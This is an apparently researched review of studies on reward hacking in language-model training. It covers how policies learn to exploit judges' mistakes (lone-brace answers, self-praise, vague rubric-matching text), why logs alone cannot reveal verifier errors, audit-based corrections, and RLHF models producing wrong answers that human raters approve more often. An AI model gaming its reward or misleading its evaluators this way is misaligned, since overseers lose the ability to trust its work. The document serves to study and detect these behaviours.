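Lyu and colleagues predicted before training that the first pattern would win at around step 82, and probably between steps 44 and 153. It won at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in all six runs, and in each run that pattern was weaker than the other on one of the factors.

The timing also fits a simple account in which the model starts exploiting a pattern after being rewarded for it a certain number of times. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation, and the model exploited no pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected approvals per step. That threshold probably depends on the model, the learning rate and the length of training.

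Exposure did not predict what happened after the first pattern spread. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern spread later and had replaced the first by step 300. In all three, the judge accepted the later pattern at a higher rate. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. The model must also still be writing that pattern. In the worked example, the sham explanation never took over because it had disappeared from the model's answers.

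### Why did only hard questions lead to exploitation?

All 12 runs that led to exploitation used hard questions, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No run on easy questions, which it had solved five to seven times, led to exploitation, even for patterns with up to 9.4 expected approvals per step.

GRPO's comparison within groups explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a question, each accepted response has an advantage of

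√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the judges prone to exploitation accepted roughly 20% of responses to hard questions and 64% of responses to easy ones. A successful trick therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard question and about 0.7 on an easy one. The advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard questions because few other responses to them were accepted.

For training to favour a trick, the judge also has to accept it more often than the average response. A trick accepted 61% of the time is far above an average of 20%, but slightly below the 64% average on easy questions, where training would favour ordinary attempts instead. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap between the two sets of questions, because they also drew on different sources in different proportions, but Lyu and colleagues still found a difference in acceptance rates within a single source.

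For human raters, this suggests looking for exploitation first on questions the model usually gets wrong. A test that averages over many easy questions could miss it.

### The same bias in two tasks

Wang and colleagues planted errors in judges that grade open-ended responses against a list of criteria, which is closer to what human raters do. They gave a bonus to any response with a chosen feature and trained the model Qwen3-4B on the combined score. They tested the same four features in both following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight settings.

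The table shows the step at which exploitation began. The number in brackets is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, equal to the odds of finding the feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Feature that earned a bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
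| Warm or reassuring phrases | never | 68 (1.02) |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |
| A fixed structure | 301 (0.86) | never |

Within each task, the model was later to exploit features that were more typical of failures. This result comes from only six runs, but it agrees with the experiments on conditional advantage, in which training amplified a flaw more easily if the flaw was correlated with good answers.

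The two empty cells are the most useful for diagnosis. A bonus for warm phrases led to exploitation sooner than any other bonus in the health task, but the model never exploited a bonus of the same size in the instruction-following task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour was too rare there for the model to discover, and that longer training might have changed this.

Some features are also hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each one, it produced the fixed structure in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. Even after the model had begun to exploit the bonus for structure, its use of the structure increased slowly.

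### What to measure besides the error rate

A model may not learn to exploit a systematic rater error during training, so a developer needs to know both how readily raters accept a flaw and how common that flaw was in the model's answers before training.

An evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether models will exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the model's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of questions, compared with 13% for the original. When models were trained on hard questions, they exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Ordinary answers rarely contain a lone brace, so testing a judge on them is unlikely to reveal this flaw.

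An early check can also miss later exploitation. Self-praise rose sharply only after about 460 steps in both tasks, so a developer who inspected the model at step 300 might have concluded that the bias was harmless. Blocking one known flaw also helps only temporarily. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading pattern, the model exploited another one 10 to 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

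### From planted errors to human raters

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, and few used models larger than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses when they repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. A larger model might also exploit flaws that no one had thought to list, and the detectors in these studies would miss them.

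The triggers are a bigger problem. No attentive person would accept a lone brace as the answer to a mathematics question, so its exposure with human raters is close to zero. Features that sway people, such as confidence or length, have higher exposure without being planted, because models already produce them often. Suppose a tenth of a model's responses are wrong but confident, and raters accept 60% of these. In a batch of 256 responses, about 15 would earn approval, many more than the 1.92 at which Lyu and colleagues first saw exploitation.

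People are also less consistent than a keyword rule. A bias might persuade a rater half the time, and Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger that worked half the time had no effect. But their model could learn to do the sums, and correct sums always earned approval. When a question is beyond the model, a confident wrong answer that passes half the time may be its best option. The results on hard questions make this case more worrying than the keyword experiment alone suggests.

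A little evidence comes from real human errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models. This shows that human error can do more harm than small random flips, but because the mistakes were in written reference answers, it doesn't show that a model learned to exploit a rater's judgement.

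In a setup closer to ordinary RLHF, Lv and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of open-ended answers, stopping at different points so that the models agreed with held-out ratings 65%, 75% or 85% of the time. The policies trained with the 75% and 85% models were about equally good, while the one trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. The less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, so the weakest policy may just have had too little signal to learn from. It may instead have exploited its reward model, but the study did not measure which mistakes became more common.

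## Do mistakes in the model's favour multiply as training goes on?

When researchers haven't planted a judge's errors themselves, they have no error-free version of the judge to compare it with. The closest substitute is to have better evaluators check its verdicts throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical and scientific questions.

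### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good response. A language-model judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria judged met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in each subject.

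Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same criteria. The panel played no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of criteria in each subject.

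Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the checkpoint before. They define

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion does not count as wrongly credited if the panel disagrees about it.

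| Subject | Rate under the weak judge | Rate under the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical result with the weak judge also held for larger policies. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, and the panel is fallible. Its unanimous rejections agreed fairly well with those of human experts (about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure), but its members may share some mistakes with each other and with the training judge.

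### What the judges missed

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits and used language models to describe and sort the reasons for them. Three kinds of failure were about equally common:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. It might give one of two required facts, for example.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response never stated, often because it could be inferred from the context.
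- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting the right topic in place of a specific claim.

These proportions barely changed during training, and they were nearly the same for both subjects and both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. This is slight evidence against the exploitation explanation, which predicts a drift towards the kind of mistake the judge accepts most readily. However, the categories describe how the judge failed, and a single tendency in the policy's answers could cause all three kinds of failure. An answer that touches on many topics without much detail will meet half of one criterion, hint at another, and mention the subject of a third. Answers to medical questions did grow to about four times their original length under the weak judge. The stable proportions are therefore weak evidence either way.

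### Would the rate have risen anyway?

The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it depends on how many real gains the policy makes between checkpoints as well as on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a policy fails about 10,000 criteria and the judge wrongly credits a random 1% of them at each checkpoint. Each checkpoint will then have about 100 wrong credits, nearly all of them new. If the policy also makes 300 real gains between checkpoints, wrong credits are 100 of 400 new credits, or 25%. If real gains later fall to 50, wrong credits are 100 of 150, or 67%. The rate has more than doubled, although the judge is no worse and the policy has not exploited it.

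The exploitation rate could rise even if the weight of wrong new credits stayed constant, provided the other new credits fell. They would have to fall by about two-thirds to take the rate from 39% to 65%, and by a little over two-fifths to take it from 63% to 75%. Falls of that size are plausible, because in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose by about 5 points in the first 50 steps but stayed between 36% and 38% from step 150 onwards. The rise in the exploitation rate is therefore not enough to show exploitation.

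Other results from the same study are harder to explain this way, above all the training judge's own scores. If a better-than-chance judge made only random errors, its scores should rise only when the responses really improve. In both weak-judge runs, the panel's score stopped improving around the middle, but the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

Some of that extra reward may have been deserved, because the policy could have learned to present good content in a way the judge no longer overlooked. This could explain only a limited increase, since wrong rejections made up just 6.8% of the weak judge's medical verdicts before training and 4.4% of its scientific ones. Any further increase must have come from credits that at least one panel member rejected.

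The 32-billion-parameter policy is also evidence against the explanation. Its panel score was highest at the last checkpoint, so it was still making real gains, yet its exploitation rate rose about as much as the other policies' rates.

A lack of new gains would not make a policy worse either. HealthBench is a separate test of medical conversations, with criteria written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The fall under the weak judge is small for a single training run, but the panel's medical score also dropped about 2 points from its peak. The strong-judge run is a useful comparison because its HealthBench score had nearly stopped rising by step 300, and its exploitation rate did not climb.

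The false positive rate, here the share of all unmet criteria that the judge credits, would answer the question better because it does not depend on how fast the policy improves. The study's verdicts are enough to calculate it at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues write that training "simply produces more of the same", which suggests that the number of wrong credits grew, but interpreting that number also requires the number of unmet criteria. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both of a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and the end of training.

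Another useful check would be to draw two sets of answers from the starting model and calculate the exploitation rate between them. Both sets come from the same model, so any new credits would be due to chance. Shrinking gains could explain the whole rise in the medical rate if the rate in this check were already about 65%, but not if it were still about 39%.

### Can a fixed bias widen the gap?

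In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they compared GPT-4o-mini's score with a reference score from the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both judges graded the policy's answers to the same questions, which came from separate benchmarks.

For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

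Yang and colleagues argue that a biased judge cannot explain this divergence. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 20 points too many, its curve would stay 20 points above the true one, so one curve could not fall while the other rose.

This argument rules out a judge that overrates every response equally, but not one whose bias depends on what the response contains. Wang and colleagues planted a bonus of 0.5 for responses with a chosen feature, so the average gap was 0.5 times the share of responses with that feature. If the policy learns to raise that share from 4% to 80%, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.40, even though the judge has not changed. Such a rise is exploitation, so the example does not undermine Yang and colleagues' conclusion.

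Random error can also widen the gap when verdicts are pass or fail. If q is the share of criteria that the responses really meet, the formula for random error gives

judge's score − q = ρ+ − (ρ+ + ρ−) · q

The gap between the judge's score and q, the share of criteria actually met, grows whenever q falls. Suppose a judge credits half of all unmet criteria and rejects 5% of the met ones. If q falls from 67% to 46%, the gap widens from about 13 points to 25 without any exploitation, but the judge's score also falls, from about 80% to 71%. In the experiments, the two scores moved in opposite directions, which is therefore stronger evidence against random error than the size of the gap.

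The reference judge, Claude, might also have scored differently as training went on. Its weights were fixed, but if it is unusually harsh on long, formulaic answers, its scores would fall as such answers became common. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument cannot exclude this. They found many repeated headings and placeholder lists in the late answers that satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer reached the length limit. So the quality probably did fall, though Claude's score may not measure the fall exactly.

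In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers, so they didn't need a reference judge. They rewarded Qwen3-4B-Base based on the probability an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but when they trained for much longer, it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

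The policy was its own evaluator in that run, so the evaluator changed during training and might have become more lenient. But accuracy also peaked and then declined when Rentschler and Roberts used either of two other models as the evaluator and kept its weights fixed.

### When answers become harder to judge

A judge may also make more mistakes because the policy has become more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and check each other's solutions. The checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution when a stronger model had written it, even though the experiment didn't train any model against them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in advanced mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in Sonnet's solutions than in those of the two stronger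 models.

Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. The fixed-bias argument doesn't cover the case where training improves a policy to a similar degree. If that happens, the gap between judge and reference could widen even though the judge isn't biased towards any style of answer and the policy hasn't exploited it.

However, greater capability should also raise the reference score. It could explain a widening gap early in training, when both scores rise, but it doesn't explain the later period well, when the reference score falls.

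Answers can become harder to judge without becoming better, for example by growing longer. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, but the exploitation rate rose only under the weak judge. The comparison is imperfect because each rate measures a different judge's mistakes.

A better test would have the weak judge grade answers from both policies. If it credited unmet criteria more often for the policy trained on its grades, that would be good evidence that training had selected for the judge's particular weaknesses.

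Yang and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by changing the reward while keeping the same judge. At each step, they left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward, a method they call rubric dropout. A trick that satisfied one criterion then added nothing to the reward on steps where that criterion was left out.

Dropping half of the criteria raised Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores changed less, so dropping criteria mainly reduced the later decline. The policy's score from the training judge on the full rubric was almost the same as before, so slower learning does not explain the result. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses to a question, Claude's medical score averaged only 27.0%.

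Random errors by the judge would not have caused the decline that dropout reduced. But each of these settings had only one training run, so the 2-point improvement in medicine could be partly luck, and the result in science is stronger evidence.

### How often the judge was wrong

Yang and colleagues also compared the two judges criterion by criterion at step 600. If Claude's verdicts serve as reference labels, dividing the wrongly credited criteria by all the unmet ones gives GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate:

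| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Criteria not met | Criteria wrongly credited | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 51.3% | 41.5% | 81% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 47.7% | 37.9% | 79% |
| Science, full rubric | 54.0% | 43.4% | 80% |
| Science, half dropped | 46.6% | 34.7% | 74% |

The judge credited about four in five of the criteria that the answers failed to meet. In medicine, dropout reduced the number of wrong credits mostly because the policy met more criteria, and the false positive rate barely changed. In science, the false positive rate fell by about 6 points, which fits the exploitation explanation better. But all these figures come from the end of the comparison, and without the same measurement at step 0, they don't show how much the rate had risen.

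GPT-4o-mini may have been very lenient from the start. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had another model delete the content needed to meet the criterion but leave generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the edited responses whose full versions it had credited, and GPT-5.4-mini did so for 70%. In their training runs, too, the reward rose while a panel's score fell.

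Fan and Yoon found that credit for missing content persisted throughout training, a weaker result than a steady increase. Repeating the deletion test on the starting model's answers would help separate the judge's original leniency from the effect of training. If generic statements alone earned credit much less often at the start, the policy must have learned to write generic statements that the judge accepts.

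Natural false positives do not always multiply. According to Gupta and Joshi, the thin test suites that Zhang studied inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on new tasks, and the false credit did not grow over 800 steps. Unlike a trick that works on only one program, a vague answer can earn credit on many medical questions.

A flat exploitation rate does not rule out exploitation either, because the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues used the same rubrics as the training judge. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. When comparing medical answers with the rubrics, the panel's models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 86% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the starting model on 78%. The trained policy's answers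 were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. A policy can therefore exploit what a rubric leaves out even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

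## Can the difference be detected without a better evaluator?

The checks on training so far mostly relied on a better evaluator than the one that supplied the reward. A developer may have no such evaluator, or may find it too expensive to run at every checkpoint, but will usually have logs of every prompt, response, verdict and update. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that even complete logs cannot guarantee an answer. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

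### Correct responses and accepted errors

Moya and colleagues divide accepted responses into correct ones and accepted errors, their term for false positives. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so

share accepted = share correct + share of accepted errors

Suppose the share of responses that evaluators accept rises from 70% to 90% during training. Accepted correct responses may have risen from 60% to 80% of all responses while accepted errors stayed at 10%, or accepted correct responses may have fallen to 30% while accepted errors rose to 60%. The average reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total accepted.

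Accepted errors can become more common even if the verifier scores them no higher than correct responses. The idealized formula for RLHF would leave the ratio between the two unchanged, but training by small gradient steps can favour whatever the model already does most. In simulations that began with two-thirds of responses accepted, correctness rose when errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The outcome also depended on which features the correct, wrong and rejected responses shared.

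### Why the logs are not enough

Two hypothetical training runs use the same verifier, starting model, prompts and random numbers. In the clean run, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the flawed run some accepted responses are wrong. The model writes the same first response in both runs, and the verifier gives it the same verdict, because the verdict depends on the response and not on whether it is correct. The update is therefore the same, and both runs begin the second step with identical models. The same argument applies at every later step, so the logs never differ, however long training lasts.

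An alarm that uses only the logs must go off equally often in both runs. If it catches the flawed run 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm in the clean run 90% of the time. More detailed logging does not help, since the proof already covers logs that include the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not reveal which ones. If we swap the labels in the flawed run, so that every correct response becomes an error and every accepted error becomes correct, the new version also contains errors and produces the same logs. Because the logs are the same, a monitor will give any particular response the same label in both versions, and that label will be wrong in one of them. A monitor that guesses at random still has at least a one-half chance of being wrong about that response in one of the versions.

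The swap also rules out correcting training from the logs alone. Any such correction would change the model identically in both versions, so if it made errors rarer in one, it would make correct responses rarer in the other. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has this problem. It limits how far errors can spread, but if training has made the model more accurate, the penalty undoes some of the improvement. Moya and colleagues simulated another penalty, which discourages steep changes in reward, at several strengths. Changing the strength only changed which version benefited, and no update reduced errors while preserving correct responses in both versions.

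### What the proofs leave open

The proofs assume a fixed verifier, no false negatives and no outside information about correctness. Allowing false negatives does not help the monitor, because the pairs of runs it cannot tell apart are still possible. Changing the verifier may help. If a developer adds tests halfway through training and they reject programs that passed before, some of those programs were probably wrong, but the new tests are then a better evaluator.

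The assumption about outside information matters most. In the proofs, any accepted response could be the correct one, even a single brace given as the answer to a mathematics problem, which anyone reading the logs would rule out. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude some possibilities, and that a monitor may work well on a particular task.

In the experiments with planted bonuses, Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses, overall scores and grading criteria, but not the separate scores for quality and bias. The agent compared early responses with late ones, looked for a possible trick and measured how its frequency changed. It found exploitation in all six runs, and its best version was off by an average of 20 steps in estimating when the exploitation began. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three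 of the six.

The agent had no better evaluator to consult, but a language model has general knowledge of what a good answer looks like, for example that adding self-praise to medical advice does not improve it. These results cover only runs in which exploitation occurred, so they do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### What repeated ratings can reveal

A developer can detect random rater error without knowing which answers are good, because the error makes ratings inconsistent. The same person may accept a response on Monday and reject it on Friday, and this inconsistency appears in the logs. Suppose raters accept a certain bad answer 30% of the time. Two independent ratings of it will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the answer is either good or bad, one of the two ratings must be wrong whenever they disagree.

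Repeated ratings, like the scores of several judges, cannot expose a mistake that they all share. If ratings disagree less as training goes on, the answers may therefore have become better or just more persuasive.

Agreement among a model's answers can be a poor guide to whether they are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that used the model's most common answer to each question as the reference answer. The accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Methods for stabilizing this kind of training delayed such collapses in several studies but could not correct a majority that was systematically wrong.

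### How many audits are enough?

An audit helps by obtaining a reference label for an accepted response, which rules out every possible version of the truth that disagrees with the label. To estimate how common errors are, the developer should audit a random sample of accepted responses.

If 10% of accepted responses are wrong, the chance that 30 random audits find no errors is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only 1% are wrong, that chance is 74%, and it takes about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Thirty audits without an error are therefore good evidence only that the share of errors is below about 10%.

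One audited error proves that the evaluator accepted an error, but not that training made such errors more common. To show that, the developer needs audits at several points in training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's mistakes may not hold equally well across models, so a policy at step 400 may differ enough from the policy at step 0 to need its own audits.

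Measuring growth in the error rate also takes more audits than detecting a single error. Suppose the share of accepted responses that are wrong doubles from 10% to 20%. With 30 audits at each point, chance moves the measured difference by about nine percentage points, so the increase could easily go unnoticed. With 300 at each point, chance moves it by about three.

The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that a verifier accepts, which differs from the share of accepted responses that are bad. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the false positive rate from a small labelled sample. Suppose every response a verifier rejects is bad. If it at first accepts 60% of responses, and audits show that 10% of these are wrong, its false positive rate is 6/(6 + 40), or 13%. If it later accepts 90%, and audits again show that 10% of these are wrong, the rate rises to 9/(9 + 10), or 47%.

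The audits gave the same result both times, although the false positive rate had more than tripled. A developer should therefore combine audit results with the acceptance rate. If the evaluator sometimes rejects good responses, the developer must also audit some rejected responses.

Auditing every response is possible when an exact check exists. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier, based on rules written as code, also scored every response. This showed the gap between the reward given and the true reward at every step. Training against one of the flawed verifiers led to a lower true reward than training against the exact one in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. Few tasks have rules that a program can check this exactly.

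### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also change what the model learns. Moya and colleagues use them to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more common, then move the parameters in the opposite direction. They first remove the part of this update that would change the total acceptance rate, so any drop in accepted errors comes with an equal rise in accepted correct responses. If the developer audits only a quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times.

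Their test used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest was not, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. It then trained for 20 rounds of 16 responses each, with these average results over five runs:

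| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simpler correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Simpler correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Ordinary training and training with a quarter of accepted responses audited ended with almost the same acceptance rate, but the model from ordinary training was nearly always wrong, while the one trained with audits was nearly always right. Auditing a quarter took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

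The simpler correction skips the step that protects the acceptance rate. It ended about equally well but took longer. With full auditing, it was 65.6% correct after five rounds, compared with 85.0% for the version that includes that step.

This was an easy case for audits. The model had one obvious trick, the audit labels were always right, and errors made up 56% of accepted responses at the start, so even a few audits would find some. The theoretical guarantee also requires audits to cover all the errors and the correction to outweigh the pressure from the reward. In practice, human auditors may share some of the raters' blind spots, and errors may be much rarer. If only a few labels are available for correction, random selection may not be the best way to use them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labeling 20% of the problems prevented a collapse in majority-vote training when researchers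 targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose the problems at random.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no audits at all. In their rubric experiment, they compared how the policy answers a question normally with how it answers when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. They then measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric:

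self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, while the judge's score peaked near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter policy.

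A developer could use the gap's peak to decide when to stop training, though the benefit in these medical runs was small. Stopping there lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the judge's peak.

A peak in the gap alone does not distinguish exploitation from random error, because noisy verdicts can also stop a policy from improving. But if the judge's score keeps rising after the gap stops closing, random error is a poor explanation, as it is when the panel's score stalls.

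In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report another early signal. They probed models during training for the ability to judge correctness, predict what the evaluator would accept and reason about the difference. Even while exploitation was still rare, the resulting score predicted when it would begin and how severe it would become.

These findings are compatible with the impossibility results, which concern methods that must work whatever the truth about the accepted responses. The gap depends only on the policy and the text of the questions and rubrics, so swapping the labels of correct and wrong responses would leave it unchanged. The gap worked because, on these tasks, the policy wrote much better answers when it could see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave those answers 75% to 83% throughout training, at least 45 points more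 than the policy's ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues needed the panel to establish this, and a developer who relies on the gap in a new subject assumes that seeing the rubric improves the policy's answers as much there.

The gap can also mislead if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, even though judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the starting model's answers.

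## Did training make human raters easier to mislead?

Most of the evaluators discussed so far were programs or language models. In the best-known test with people, Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked human evaluators to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The evaluators approved many more of the wrong answers produced after RLHF. A later re-examination found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. These problems barely strengthen the case for random error, but they make it much less clear that ordinary training would have the same effect.

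### How the study worked

The first task, described at the start, was to choose and defend one of two answers to a question about a long passage. The questions came from the QuALITY data set, and three to five people without a time limit had decided the correct answers. The second task used programming problems from the APPS data set. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

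Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for each task, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For the question-answering task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

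For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. The verdicts from this rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

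For the final evaluation, 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers to questions about passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators could read the full passage or run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They weren't told which model had written an answer, and they never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

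The table compares their verdicts on the starting model and the trained model. Each setting used 250 questions.

| Training | Rise in approval | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

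The models' actual correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. After the models' training, they gave 100% confidence to more of the wrong answers about passages and 75% confidence to more of the wrong programs.

### Do random mistakes explain the rise?

If the evaluators' errors were random, they should have approved the same share of wrong answers from both models. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so a shift towards harder questions cannot explain the rise. The comparison is even closer in the passage task, where each question had only one wrong option. Both models must have chosen it, so the evaluators were judging two arguments for the same wrong answer.

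Judging by how Wen and colleagues sampled the questions, about 100 in each setting met this condition. With that many, chance alone would move the difference between the two rates by about seven percentage points, but the actual rises were between 18 and 24 points.

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Inattention could raise the rate to about 50%, but would not easily raise it further. With 250 questions, chance could shift the rate by at least three points either way, so the excess over 50% is probably real but not certain.

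To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three settings, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

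Evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's work either. They used the full three minutes on the passages with both models, but this is weak evidence because the time limit could have hidden a difference. In the programming task, which gives better evidence, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

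Those tests show most clearly how the evaluators went wrong. A wrong program from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests, even though the evaluators wrote them during the study and they were not used in training. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on testing. These programs were less likely to contain the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

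The published examples do not settle whether the wrong programs had simply become closer to correct. In one, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, but in another it passed 26.8% and the starting model's program passed none. Even if the programs had improved on average, the reward favoured programs whose faults a few simple tests would miss, and those faults became more common.

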